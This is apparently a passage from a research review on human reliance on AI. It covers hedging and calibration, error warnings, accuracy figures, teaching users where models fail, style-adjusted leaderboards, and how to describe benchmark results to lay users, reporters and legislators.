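Telling the model to hedge made its wording more informative. Percentages separated right answers from wrong ones even better, but they were too far from the true success rates to take literally. Training a small open model on suitable examples also improved its hedging.

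Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared the same kinds of signal on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The models' internal scores were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model repeated its answer when asked again, then hedges, then stated percentages. Steyvers and colleagues also found that models' wording conveys less about their accuracy than their internal scores do.

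More recent models differ greatly in how often they hedge. Kelly and colleagues found that when models were wrong, Anthropic's had expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. The researchers didn't count hedges in right answers, so these figures don't show which company's hedges are most informative. But if a model rarely hedges when it is wrong, an unhedged answer gives little reassurance. Even if OpenAI's models never hedged when they were right, the absence of a hedge would lower the odds of a mistake by only 7%.

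Readers also interpret the same hedge differently. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of several languages for the lowest and highest probability that an AI seemed to assign to its answer. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities to confident wording than speakers of the other languages did. With only seven to ten people per language, some of these differences may be due to the individuals sampled rather than their language.

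The data from Tao and colleagues probably make hedges look clearer than they are. The team tried to remove careless answers by discarding scores far from the average, and kept about 12,800 of 50,000. Some of the discarded scores may have come from careful people who understood the words differently.

### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

A general warning is the easiest remedy for a company to add, but it is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can help people tell them apart only if it makes them check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change whether medical students took its advice on a diagnosis. In another, drawing attention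 to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the particular false claims they read.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found one case in which a warning did help. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice unchanged, and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third saw it with highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

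The last three versions generally reduced people's reliance on bad advice, but they tended to reduce reliance on good advice too. Only the reminder made people better at choosing between the advice and their own answer, and only on the logic questions. This may be because people can reread an argument to find the flaw, but can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

Highlighting had the least effect on reliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) also describes earlier experiments in which some ways of showing uncertainty helped and others didn't. Blanchard and colleagues think sources are more promising than explanations because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. This benefit depends on people opening the sources, and most of the students who used Copilot didn't.

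### Accuracy figures and technical details

An accuracy figure is more specific than a warning, but it can also make people trust the AI on tasks it does poorly. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier research in which information about a system's accuracy made people rely on the system more.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, compared a single overall accuracy figure with more detailed ones. Their 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone. Others had help from a simulated AI and were told it was 90% accurate. A third group had the same AI and the same overall figure, but also saw a lower accuracy figure whenever an item was of a type the AI often got wrong.

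People with the detailed figures did better than people working alone when judging the reviews and the birds, but not the satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. They did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw only the 90% figure. Each group had only about 25 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

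The detailed figures helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker, which the AI identified correctly only 20% of the time. People who had seen only the overall figure did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the detailed figures prevented this. The overall figure was also false, because the AI got only 22 of the 30 items (73%) right. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a company's headline figure doesn't apply to the user's tasks.

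Technical details can raise people's opinion of an AI without indicating how accurate it is. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students feedback on a practice job interview. The students thought the feedback came from an AI, but researchers had scored the interviews by hand. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a basic model from 150 interview transcripts, and the rest read that Meta had built an advanced one trained on 63 million news articles.

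Students who read about the advanced model agreed more with the feedback and were more willing to use it. They also shifted their ratings of their own answers further toward the system's. Their trust ratings were not significantly higher, but with so few students a modest difference would be easy to miss.

Neither description could help the students tell good feedback from bad, though it is reasonable to expect more from a large company's model when you know nothing else about it. Descriptions can also lower reliance, as happened when Dreyfuss and Raux called their AI a "black box".

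### Teaching people where AI fails

Telling people which tasks an AI fails at should help them know when to check it. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5. Twenty people decided whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. They then learned about its strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen got better at predicting where it would fail.

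After the lessons, participants improved on some subjects and got worse on others. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary maths but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, apparently because they applied the lessons to the wrong questions. No group saw the questions twice without the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who may learn such lessons more easily than most people.

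An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that similar lessons didn't help people answer exam questions with a language model. Stringham and colleagues give two possible reasons. The lessons, which a program had written, may have been inaccurate. People may also have recognized that the AI was likely to fail but been unable to answer the question themselves, a problem that also limited the matching rule.

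To decide which weaknesses are worth teaching, Stringham and colleagues use two measures:

coverage = wrong answers of this kind / all wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers of this kind / right answers of this kind

Researchers searched a set of school maths problems for kinds of question that a model gets wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such kinds, which covered 38% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%. As models improve, there may be fewer simple rules to teach people about where the models fail.

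Most of the wrong answers in the test by Kelly and colleagues came from misreading pictures, so a warning about pictures would cover most of the mistakes. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol got only 2.7% of all the questions wrong. Even if all of those mistakes involved pictures, it would have got fewer than 5% of the picture questions wrong. "Don't use it for pictures" would be bad advice, because it would rule out far more right answers than wrong ones. It would be more useful to tell people to check its answers about pictures when a mistake would be serious.

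### Rankings adjusted for style

Many people learn which model is best from a leaderboard, and some leaderboards try to remove the effect of style on people's votes. A common method estimates each model's strength together with how much voters reward a feature such as length or bold text:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + w × (style of A − style of B)

Here *w* is the weight that voters give to the feature, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths. For example, in votes from the French arena Compar:IA, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning. Suppose model A uses that much more bold text than model B and wins 55% of their contests. Its odds are 55 to 45, or 1.22. Dividing by 1.11 gives 1.10, so its expected win rate without the extra bold text is about 52%.

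This removes only the features that the analysts measured. An assertive tone may still win votes, and so may streaming if other answers appear all at once. If two answers have the same length and formatting but one contains a plausible mistake, voters who miss the mistake may still choose that answer.

Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how often a model is right. The best of ten models could fail a third of the time on the tasks readers care about. Researchers have compared adjusted rankings with benchmarks, but those comparisons don't show whether reading the rankings helps people judge AI better.

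### Rewriting "scores 97% on a benchmark"

Someone who reads that a model "scores 97% on a benchmark" may expect it to get 97% of their own questions right. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 97.3% in the test by Kelly and colleagues. A more useful description would be:

In a test that Google researchers published in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol answered 97% of 544 short questions correctly on a single try. It used its highest reasoning setting and no tools. Most people find the questions easy, but the researchers chose ones that earlier AI models had sometimes got wrong. When the model was given four versions of a question four times each, it got all 16 answers right in 87% of the sets. Across the 18 models in the test, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, such as miscounting objects or misjudging directions. If each mistake costs $20, an error rate of 2.7% would cost $540 per thousand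 answers.

The last sentence has to change with the use. For the small business that reads receipts, checking is worthwhile if more than 2.5% of receipts contain an error. The test's error rate was 2.7%, but with the margin of error it could be anywhere from 1.2% to 4.2%, so the owner can't tell from the test whether checking is worthwhile. Receipts may also be easier or harder than the test questions. The owner would learn more by checking a few hundred receipts and counting the mistakes.

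Most lay users need only a sentence or two, such as "GPT-6.2 Sol rarely gets easy questions wrong, but check its answer if it has to count things or work out directions in a picture." They also need to know whether they are using the model and reasoning setting being described, because the model's score for consistent success fell by about 18 to 20 points at low reasoning effort.

A model's score can also be a poor predictor of what people achieve with it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary sources of information.

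A reporter needs the full description, because the same results could support the headline "AI aces easy questions" or "AI can't reliably do one in eight simple tasks". The reporter should also mention that Google was testing a competitor's model alongside its own, and that the questions were not a random sample of what people ask. Small differences between models don't deserve a headline. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Sol by half a percentage point on a single try, and each score had a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

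A **legislator** needs to know which models a law would cover and how often people would use them. Suppose a bill would let an agency use AI to read a million benefit applications. An error rate of 2.7% would mean 27,000 mistakes, and the legislator would want to know who finds them and what happens to the applicants in the meantime. The agency might also choose a cheaper model, such as OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, which got 75% of the questions right on a single try but succeeded consistently on only 26% of the sets. The test is hardly relevant to a bill about cyberattacks or loss of control.

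The experiments described here tested only two parts of such a description on readers: overall accuracy figures, which can mislead people about an AI's weak spots, and descriptions of typical failures, which helped with some tasks and not others. They didn't test whether readers benefit from knowing the model's version, the date, how often it succeeds consistently or the consequences of an error. The argument for including these details is that the figures mean little without them, but a longer description may put people off reading it.

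Researchers could test which description improves people's judgment by telling half of a group that a model "scores 97% on a benchmark" and giving the other half a full description of its capability. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the model had correctly answered each of several questions, some with pictures and some without, and decide which answers to pay to have checked. The experiment would measure calibration, discrimination and decisions.
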